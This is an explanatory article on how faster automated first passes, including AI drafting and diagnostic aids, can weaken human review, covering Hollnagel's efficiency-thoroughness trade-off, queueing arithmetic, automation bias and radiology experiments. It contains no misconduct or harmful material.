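# Efficiency versus safety in automated processes: when speed reduces the scrutiny that high-stakes decisions need

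## What is the trade-off between speed and scrutiny?

Many organisations now use software to start work that a person used to begin. A program marks suspect regions on a brain scan, compares a welfare recipient's declared income with tax records, or drafts a change to a live computer system, and a person then approves, corrects or rejects the result. Throughput, the number of cases a process completes in a given time, usually goes up. The effect on review, meaning any check by a person or machine before a draft, recommendation or decision takes effect, is harder to predict. Reviewers may face more cases each day, or check less carefully because the software is usually right. Their managers may decide that the check has become a formality and drop it. In the trade-off between speed and scrutiny, an organisation saves time but misses errors that a slower process would have caught. This trade-off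 is much older than AI, and safety researchers learned much of how it works by studying factories, cockpits and hospitals.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

The trade-off between speed and scrutiny matters little when mistakes do little harm. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) defined high-stakes decisions as those that could lead to a large financial or emotional loss and are hard to reverse. Their example is a householder on a riverbank who must decide whether to buy flood insurance and would personally bear the loss. In a hospital, a benefits office or a police force, the patient, claimant or suspect mostly bears the loss, rather than the person who made the decision. Kunreuther and colleagues touch on this split when they observe that builders cut corners and firms pollute partly because others are likely to suffer the consequences.

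A decision is high-stakes when an error can do severe harm, the harm is hard to undo, and it falls on someone other than the decider. The third condition matters for speed because whoever saves time by deciding faster does not suffer the harm if the decision is wrong.

European Union law contains a similar test. Under *Article 7* of the AI Act, the European Commission may add new uses of AI to the high-risk list. It must weigh, among other things, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, how much power the organisation using the system holds over them, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. On that reading, a wrongful arrest would not count as easily reversible even if the police released the suspect the next morning. The Act's rules start to apply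 to one group of high-risk systems in December 2027 and to a second group in August 2028.

Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that the prospect of a catastrophic error does little to stop people relying on rules of thumb. In one experiment they describe, only 22 per cent of participants asked for any probabilities before judging a set of risky managerial decisions. The exercise differs from making decisions on a hospital ward, but it counts against the assumption that people slow down and scrutinise decisions more carefully when the stakes are high.

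### Hollnagel's principle

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, gave the trade-off its best-known form in his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*, where ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People and organisations divide their limited time between preparing or checking an activity and carrying it out. When managers press for output, people become less thorough until they meet the target, while pressure for safety makes them less efficient. In a presentation of the same name, Hollnagel (2013) concluded that nobody can maximise both at once and that no activity can be expected to succeed without a minimum of each.

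Gordon Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, defines efficiency as reaching a goal with the least time, effort and resources, and thoroughness as analysing the situation until one can be confident that the activity will work and have no unwanted side effects. Too much efficiency leads to wrong actions, and too much thoroughness leads to actions that come too late. Hollnagel's example, which Rick Darby quotes in AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), is a radar operator trying to identify an approaching object as friend or foe. Either a wrong identification or waiting for certainty might be fatal.

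Baxter lists several reasons people trade scrutiny for speed: short or uncertain time, the habit of taking the easiest path, the wish to keep something in reserve for surprises, and pressure from colleagues and employers, as when the official priority is "safety first" but the daily practice is to be ready on time. The trade can save a lot of time. Hollnagel timed the clearances that controllers give to aircraft approaching Frankfurt and found that the standard wording took about 4.7 seconds and a clipped, unofficial version about 3.0. With some 14 transmissions per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second on each transmission frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour.

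Hollnagel also collected the phrases people use to excuse a skipped check, such as "It looks fine" and "It is normally OK, there is no need to check". Two others are that a colleague has already checked the item and that a colleague will check it later. When one person relies on the first assumption and another relies on the second, a process designed to have two checks has none. This can easily happen with software, since a developer can count on the human reviewer to catch what the program misses while the reviewer counts on the program.

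A person adjusts by feel and slows down when something looks odd. Baxter points out that a machine trades speed against scrutiny only where its designers have built that in, and then follows a fixed procedure. Designers can, for instance, write a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person. Without such a rule, an odd case may go through as fast as an easy one.

### Why success and failure look alike

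Hollnagel's book, subtitled *Why Things That Go Right Sometimes Go Wrong*, includes a story from a 1931 manual on industrial accidents. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of using a push stick. He said he had always worked that way. At about twenty boards a day for three months, he had done it more than 1,500 times without injury, and the shortcut had made him a productive worker. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) makes the general point that things go right and go wrong in the same way, and that whatever fails today has usually worked many times before.

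Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009) retells a medical case from the book in which several shortcuts combined. A farmer wanted to start cancer treatment before the hay season. His oncologist, who saw 35 other patients on the day of the first visit and was about to leave for a two-week conference, scheduled chemotherapy for stomach cancer before the final pathology report arrived. The report's front page showed the oncologist's own diagnosis in large type, and its second page gave a different diagnosis, lymphoma, in small type. The pathologist did not phone, nobody noticed the discrepancy, and the farmer died after five months on the wrong drugs. If the two diagnoses had agreed, these shortcuts would have looked like good organisation.

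Hollnagel concludes that trading thoroughness for speed is "never wrong in itself". He cites work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which employees follow every written procedure exactly and work slows drastically. He also notes that emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies.

Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, disputes much of this in *Safety-III* (2026). She finds "the same way" too vague to mean anything. When a driver fails to brake in time and crashes, an investigator needs to learn what differed from the times when a driver stopped safely. She also distrusts lessons from success, because people who skip a step without harm conclude that it was unnecessary and keep skipping it until conditions change.

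Both accounts fit the saw operator, and they are compatible on the practical point. His record was very weak evidence of safety. Even 1,500 harmless passes cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a risk of one injury in 500. An organisation that drops a check and sees nothing go wrong for some months is in a similar position if serious errors are rare. Leveson goes further on design. A hospital can instruct its staff to check which tube delivers oxygen and which delivers medication, or it can buy connectors that do not fit the wrong tube. These are more expensive and less efficient than universal connectors, but they remove the hazard without requiring anyone to spend time on a check. Hollnagel is right that a person at a given task cannot maximise speed and care together, but changing the task can change how much care is lost at a given speed.

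### Where a check can sit

An organisation can place a check before an output takes effect, while the process is running, or after the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for the people in these positions. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and examines overall performance. Developers can also test a system at design time, before it handles any real case.

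The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, regards the moment before an output takes effect as the most consequential, because a person can still prevent the harm. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also describes how reviewers using such software react to a finished proposal instead of building a judgement from the facts of the case. That proposal already rests on choices about which data matter. If reviewers accept it mainly because a machine produced it, which is one form of automation bias, the decision is in effect automatic even if a person signs it. Reviewers also need time that fits the task, since judging whether a driver in a photograph is committing an offence takes longer than confirming that the photograph shows a person driving.

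Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used software to compare tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for validating the resulting debt notices, but according to EDPS, internal targets put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

A check during the process relies on someone who watches and can interrupt. Programmers who use AI coding agents, which carry out many steps on their own, have been moving toward this kind of check. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reported on a study by the AI company Anthropic of its agent Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users granted it more freedom as they gained experience. Digital Watch,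 in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, noted that experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. They had shifted from approving each step to watching the run. Figures on approvals and interruptions do not measure whether more errors got through as a result. Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt such monitoring in 1983, when she argued that a person cannot verify in real time a machine that does the job better, and can only judge whether its results seem acceptable.

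Automation can most easily strengthen checks made after the event, because software can record every case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient with a developer who looks for declining performance across many cases over days or weeks. Some faults, such as unequal treatment of different groups, become visible only across many cases. A later audit can protect future patients, but it comes too late for someone who has already suffered harm that is hard to undo, so it is a poor replacement for prior review in high-stakes work. Gaube and colleagues judge any oversight arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature alone is not enough. EDPS (2026) adds that the effort should match the risk, with formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and lighter methods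 elsewhere.

### Counting the errors that get through

Three quantities make the trade-off measurable. The draft error rate is the share of first-pass outputs that contain an error that matters, before any review. The detection rate is the share of those errors that review catches. An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches the patient, citizen, customer or live system. They fit together in one line:

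escaped errors = cases × draft error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a process handles 1,000 cases and 5 per cent of the drafts, or 50, are wrong. Reviewers who detect 80 per cent of the wrong drafts catch 40 and miss 10. If the same reviewers work faster and their detection rate halves to 40 per cent, they catch 20 and miss 30. The number of missed errors triples because the share that reviewers miss rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

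| Process | Cases | Wrong drafts | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 5% wrong, 80% detected | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Weaker review: 5% wrong, 40% detected | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Weaker review, better drafts: 1.5% wrong, 40% detected | 1,000 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Higher throughput: 5% wrong, 80% detected | 3,000 | 150 | 120 | 30 |

Better drafts can make up for weaker review, as the third row shows, but in this example the draft error rate has to fall to a third of its old level to do so. In the last row, review is as good as before and the share of cases that go wrong is still 1 per cent, but thirty people suffer an error because the process now handles three times as many cases. Whether that is worse depends partly on what would have happened to the additional 2,000 people while they waited.

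The arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that reviewers never turn a correct draft into a wrong one, although Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors. It also treats the program's error rate and the reviewers' detection rate as independent. But a more accurate program may leave mistakes that are harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely find any may stop looking, which researchers call complacency. A forecast that assumes better drafts and a constant detection rate of 80 per cent may therefore be too hopeful. Whether a faster process is worth having depends not only on the number of escaped errors but also on the break-even error cost, which is the cost per escaped error at which the errors use up all the time saved.

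A faster process lets a larger share of errors through when reviewing gets worse by more than the drafts get better. It is still unclear when this happens in real work, and when an organisation can speed up without letting it happen.

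## How does a faster process lose its checks?

A faster first pass can weaken the checks that follow it in at least six ways. Reviewers may fall behind, stop reading the underlying evidence, trust the machine too much, overlook errors that have become rare, copy one another, or work to targets that reward only output. Queueing theory shows how a backlog grows, and basic probability shows that a second check adds little when the second reviewer copies the first. Laboratory experiments support the claims that people trust machines too much and overlook rare errors. People may also read less when they approve a draft than when they write one, and examine less when managers count only output. Both effects are plausible, but researchers have measured them much less, and they are largely inferences.

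### Drafts arrive faster than reviewers can read them

Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on an average draft and can therefore handle six an hour. The reviewer's load is the share of working time that incoming drafts require, so 4.8 drafts an hour make a load of 80 per cent. Because drafts arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, a queue forms even when the reviewer has time to spare overall. In the simplest model, a draft waits this long before anyone looks at it:

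average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time

At 80 per cent load, the wait is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 × 10 = 40 minutes. At 95 per cent load, it is 190 minutes, even though less than one extra draft arrives per hour.

Once the load exceeds 100 per cent, the backlog keeps growing. If a new drafting tool doubles the flow from 4.8 to 9.6 drafts an hour, the reviewer falls behind by 3.6 drafts every hour and ends an eight-hour day with about 29 unread drafts, which is nearly five hours of work. Unless the organisation adds reviewers or limits the number of drafts, the reviewer must cut the average review to about six minutes or pass some drafts unread.

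Drafting software can also lengthen a queue by making the work less predictable. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that needs an hour on average to do a task by hand. With AI, someone reviews each draft for half an hour, but 15 per cent of the drafts contain an error that gets through and comes back for a long repair. Including repairs, each task takes an average of 51 minutes of human time with AI, a saving of 15 per cent. But an occasional long job holds up everything behind it. If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. For a busier team, with nine tasks every ten hours, AI shortens the wait from almost five hours to about three, because the manual team is so close to overload that even a small time saving helps a lot. AI can help an overloaded team, but only if review and repairs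 together take less time than doing the task by hand, however fast the drafting is.

Bartolucci and Vivo also worked out how a sensible reviewer would respond to a long queue. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer examines a draft only if its apparent chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a unit of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

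As the review queue grows, the cost of reviewer time rises, and so does the threshold for reading a draft. In one worked case, risky drafts became more common, which lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11 to 33 per cent. A reviewer following the rule would then pass, unread, a draft with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. These numbers are illustrative and come from a model, not a workplace, but the model shows that reviewers can end up checking less just when errors become more frequent, even if nobody is lazy or too trusting. It also shows why it matters who bears the harm. A benefits office that counts the cost of handling a complaint, but not the claimant's lost income, will underestimate the cost of a missed error and skip more drafts than it should.

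arXiv, the online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, ran into this problem in 2026. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. AI tools removed that limit. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to double again, to 40,363. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

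In October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The archive chose to restrict submissions instead of shortening the check, although this holds back productive authors of good papers. A hospital or a benefits office would find it much harder to make people wait until the next month.

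### Approving a draft takes less reading than writing one

A benefits officer who writes a decision letter by hand has to state the claimant's income. She opens the payslips to find the figure and may notice that two of them come from different employers. If software supplies the letter with the income already filled in, she can approve it after confirming only that it reads well. The process has lost a check that no procedure listed, because reading the payslips was part of writing the letter.

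Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, divide a decision into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an option and carrying it out. Many AI tools do both the analysis and the choosing. The person then works backwards from the tool's answer to judge whether the evidence fits it, which can introduce bias. Asking people to commit to their own judgement first may make them think harder, but they still have to interpret a separate analysis afterwards, and they may cling to their first answer.

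Someone reviewing a finished proposal also cannot see what its maker left out. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist and formally makes the final choice. By reading the list closely, the recruiter can spot a weak candidate on it, but not a strong one who was left off.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a version of this problem in industrial plants. Operators came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Their mental picture of the plant took time to build and consisted mostly of predictions and decisions, with few raw readings. An operator who only supervised the automatic controls lacked that picture and had to act on very little information when something went wrong. Bainbridge also observed that people following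 a computer's advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the steps themselves.

Supervisors' skills also fade. The first automated plants could rely on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would lack that experience. An office that stops asking junior staff to write drafts may have the same problem years later, when it needs people who can recognise a bad draft.

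A conscientious reviewer can still read the whole file, but this uses up the time the software was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

None of this shows how much less of a file people read when they approve a letter instead of writing it. Holmberg and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and findings from a control room may not apply to a benefits office. Officers who write letters by hand may not read the whole file either, since they can copy last month's letter and change the name when they are in a hurry.

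### People rely on a machine that is usually right

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it is usually right, as when a pilot stops looking at the fuel gauge because the low-fuel warning has always worked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence that a person has or could get, as when a pilot sees a nearly empty gauge but believes the computer's report of a full tank. The two often occur together, since someone who has stopped looking will not find the contrary evidence.

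Bainbridge described the first tendency in process plants and on flight decks. She wrote that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. She drew on vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plant managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box that a reviewer has to tick before approving a draft may fail for the same reason.

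The term automation bias comes from aviation research by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues. In one experiment, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 students did simulated flight tasks. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

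The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had to watch everything themselves without an aid. On six other events, the aid's recommendations contradicted the instruments. Students followed the aid on 3.92 of those six on average, and nearly a quarter followed it on all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. That is an improvement if all events matter equally, but not if the twelve include the engine fire, and an average score would not distinguish between these cases.

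The students estimated that the aid's recommendations were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain why they followed it. Pilots or doctors might behave differently from students earning course credit with no lives at stake, which is why researchers have since run related experiments with clinicians. But the comparison with an unaided group on identical events is strong evidence that the aid caused the lapses.

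Reliance may also grow with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on AI systems that give direct answers instead of helping people deliberate. People who used such systems relied on them more over time, and were worse at detecting even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong answers. He gives no figures in the article, so it supports the direction of the effect but is little guide to its size.

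In a workplace, trust and overload can be hard to tell apart. A reviewer who approves a draft in twenty seconds may trust the software too much, or may have forty more drafts waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo explain, without assuming any psychological bias, why busy reviewers let drafts through. The distinction matters because training reviewers about automation bias will not reduce the number of drafts they have to review.

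### Reviewers miss errors that have become rare

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, whether or not a machine is involved. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

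Because of this effect, when a drafting tool improves and produces fewer wrong drafts, the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. The table applies the experiment's miss rates to a process in which the share of wrong drafts falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

| Drafts | Share wrong | Wrong drafts | Share missed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |
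| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

At the same volume, the better tool still cuts escaped errors from 16 to 3, although a manager who assumed that reviewers would go on missing only 16 per cent of errors would have expected fewer than two. More errors escape than before only in the last row, where the organisation has used the tool to produce ten times as many drafts.

Review looks less useful after the improvement, because reviewers who used to catch 84 errors in every 1,000 drafts now catch seven. A manager may reasonably ask whether seven corrections justify reading 1,000 drafts. The answer depends on how much harm each uncorrected error would have done.

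It is uncertain how far the effect applies to documents. Finding a tool in a picture takes a second or two, while finding a flaw in a legal argument takes sustained reading, so the percentages in the table should not be used to forecast results in a real office. If the remaining errors are also subtler, reviewers could miss more of them than rarity alone would suggest.

### The second check starts to copy the first

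Many organisations ask two people to check important work. If each catches 80 per cent of the errors and they work independently, the second reader misses a fifth of the 20 per cent that the first missed, so only 4 per cent get through. If the second reader simply follows the first, 20 per cent get through, the same as with one reader. Out of 50 wrong drafts, ten would get through instead of two. If the second reader examines half of the cases properly and accepts the first reader's judgement on the rest, 12 per cent get through.

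Efforts to save time can easily weaken this independence. A shared screen may show the second reader the first reader's verdict before they begin, and agreeing is quicker than starting again. Or both readers may work from the same AI summary of a patient's record. If the summary omits an allergy, neither will learn of it without opening the record, even if they form their opinions separately. The World Economic Forum article raises the same worry about companies, asking where constructive disagreement would begin if every team started from the same machine-generated synthesis.

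Using a second AI system as the checker does not automatically solve the problem. Two systems trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes, and a checker that receives the first system's reasoning along with its answer may accept a wrong answer because of that reasoning. A checker that works differently, for example by comparing each figure in a letter with the original payslip, is likely to be more independent than one that judges whether the letter sounds right.

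Even two readers who never communicate will usually miss more than 4 per cent of errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader catches 95 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones. Each reader still catches 80 per cent overall, but both miss 0.25 per cent of the easy errors and about 12 per cent of the hard ones, so more than 6 per cent escape in total. How independent two checks are is a question of fact, and an organisation that multiplies its reviewers' miss rates together is assuming the most favourable case, that they are fully independent.

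### Managers count output, and errors spread further

An organisation can easily count how many cases its staff close in a day, but measuring how carefully they examined each case is much harder. An approval without comments or corrections looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the case or ten seconds. If managers reward staff for the number of cases they close, careful reviewers appear slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme had internal targets for the number of cases closed.

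Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and standardised procedures push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance, and that relying on the machine becomes a rational choice. The effort of disagreeing adds to this pressure, because many systems let a reviewer approve a draft with one click but require a written explanation to reject it. The World Economic Forum article warns that human oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from an AI recommendation. These arguments rest on experience and related research, not on a measurement of how many more errors escape when an organisation introduces an output target. A target could also do some good if reviewers had been spending time on trivial corrections.

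Output figures can mislead managers in a second way, by omitting the time other people spend repairing errors. In the example by Bartolucci and Vivo, the AI route takes 51 minutes per task, of which 30 are spent on review and an average of 21 on repairing errors that the review missed. Suppose another department makes the repairs, or customers spend their own time correcting a bill. The first department then records 30 minutes per task instead of the hour that manual work takes, and reports that AI has halved its workload, although the true saving is 15 per cent. If the repairs took twice as long, the AI route would use more human time than manual work, but the department would still report the same saving.

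The faster a process runs, the more people an error also affects before someone stops it. Suppose a software fault makes 2 per cent of decisions wrong and nobody discovers it for 30 days. At 50 decisions a day, the fault affects 30 people. At 500 a day, it affects 300. A tired clerk might make as many mistakes, but only in their own cases, while a software fault recurs wherever the same conditions arise.

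Higher volume can shorten the time it takes to discover a fault if someone is counting complaints, because a suspicious pattern emerges sooner. It doesn't help when discovery depends on the calendar, as with an annual audit or an appeal that takes six months. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic controls can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it, so that operators see nothing unusual until the process is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. AI-written text often fails without obvious signs. Bartolucci and Vivo note that it weakens familiar signs of quality such as clear writing, so reviewers have less to warn them that a draft needs a closer look.

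## Do people check less carefully when AI does the first pass?

In controlled experiments, reviewers who see an AI's answer accept many errors that they would have avoided on their own. They often work faster, and in some experiments they look at less of the material. Yet their average performance usually improves, because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. The experiments measure how people respond to a machine's mistakes, not how often today's systems make them, since the researchers usually planted the mistakes or selected cases that the AI got wrong.

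### When the AI suggests the wrong answer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found one of the largest effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and grade each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

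When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists did so in 19.8 per cent of cases, moderately experienced ones in 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones in 45.5 per cent. Even the most experienced group therefore corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

The wrong suggestions may not have caused the whole drop. The 80 per cent comes from images with a correct suggestion, not from radiologists working alone, so nobody knows how well they would have graded the 12 images unaided. If those images were harder than the others, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong anyway. But there is also direct evidence that the suggestions influenced them, because inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high significantly more often than experienced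 ones did.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with an AI's recommended grades, and finally with the grades plus heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's grades by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

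When the radiologists saw the AI's grade before giving their own, they followed the wrong one in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent). When they committed to a grade before seeing the AI's, they still switched from a correct grade to the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34 per cent). Making an independent judgement first therefore made almost no difference here. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17 or 18 per cent, but the radiologists saw heatmaps only in the last round, so their growing familiarity with the AI may explain part of the improvement.

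These rates look much lower than the ones Dratsch and colleagues found, partly because Pesapane's team counted only how often radiologists followed a wrong grade. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including mistakes unrelated to the suggestion.

Dratsch and colleagues made 24 per cent of their suggestions wrong, and the Milan team 30 per cent, far more than a hospital would accept from a working system. A lower error rate gives reviewers fewer chances to go wrong, but it may also make them more trusting. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that was often wrong, and participants said they trusted it less by the end than at the start. The researchers showed 94 radiographers and radiography students X-rays of arms and hands from 21 examinations, along with the AI's feedback. The AI had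 performed well on its test images but was right on only 12 of these examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, nor when students looked at X-rays that showed an injury.

Suppose an AI gives the wrong grade to 300 of every 1,000 mammograms in a laboratory experiment, but only 30 of every 1,000 in a clinic. If radiologists follow 36 per cent of the wrong grades, as in Milan, they miss about 108 errors in the experiment and 11 in the clinic. If the AI's good record in the clinic leads them to follow 60 per cent, they miss 18 there. The laboratory experiments therefore exaggerate how many errors reviewers would miss in a clinic, but may understate the share they would miss.

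### False alarms and missed findings

An AI can mark something harmless or miss something dangerous, and reviewers may handle one of these errors much better than the other. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists respond to false alarms. They used commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one harmless spot, such as a loop in a blood vessel, on ten of the scans. The table shows how often the radiologists judged those spots certainly harmless, how many real aneurysms they found, and how long they took.

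| Readers (three per group) | False alarms judged certainly harmless: alone → with AI | Aneurysms found: alone → with AI | Seconds per scan: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 → 7 of 30 | 69% → 100% | 228 → 164 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 | 97% → 97% | 157 → 126 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 → 19 of 30 | 94% → 97% | 154 → 118 |

The software made the inexperienced readers much better at finding aneurysms but also much more suspicious of healthy vessels. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan for a false alarm 21 times with the software and nine times without it. The very experienced readers' ratings of the false alarms did not change significantly, although they read each scan 23 per cent faster with the software. Reading faster does not appear to have led them to make more errors of this kind, but the group had only three readers, so the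 experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Some of what looks like too much trust may be self-protection. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that the legal risk would compel them to follow up anything the software marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Many readers also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. The experiment did not test whether they were right to worry so little.

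In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in breast screening. They tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they assessed 60 cases without AI and the same cases six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader detected 71 per cent of those cancers when working alone but only 39 per cent with the AI, despite the group's experience.

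The eye-tracking data only partly explain why. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. That is a fall of about 6 per cent, while detection fell by nearly half. The readers may have looked at many of these cancers and then dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, so the marks affected how long they looked as well as what they concluded.

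The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect from the one Kim and colleagues saw in inexperienced readers. On healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the screening readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it. On one of these images, the marks had scores of only 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. A low score may reassure a reader, even though the mark draws attention. A simpler possible explanation is that the readers, who always did the round without AI first, had become more reluctant in general to call women back by the second round. That would have led them both to miss more cancers and to raise fewer false alarms.

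The researchers suggest that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since human readers can dismiss false alarms. That is reasonable advice when the readers are experienced in screening. But if the aneurysm results are any guide, a hospital that gives the same software to trainees would probably do many more unnecessary follow-up scans.

People can sometimes look at less without becoming less accurate. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists assessed 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, their gaze covered less of the breast, but they became better at telling the cancers from the healthy cases. A reader who skips tissue that is very unlikely to contain a tumour has more attention for the rest. The danger is mainly in cases where the AI directs attention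 to the wrong place, and good average performance can hide those cases, as it did in Skitka's flight experiment.

### Drafts and advice in plain language

A language model's draft gives reviewers less help than a marked scan, since an error can sit anywhere in a fluent paragraph and nothing points to it. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, primary care doctors answered patients' online messages with the help of AI-written drafts, some of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

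If 5 per cent of drafts were wrong and doctors caught only a third of those, about 33 of every 1,000 messages sent to patients would be wrong. Whether that would be worse than the old process depends on how many mistakes doctors make when they write the replies themselves, perhaps after a full clinic. But the miss rate does show that a doctor's approval is a weak guarantee that the draft was right.

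The time saved is also uncertain. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices. AI drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing, and could sometimes add to the doctor's work. A practice that expects to save a lot of time may press its doctors to edit less than the drafts require.

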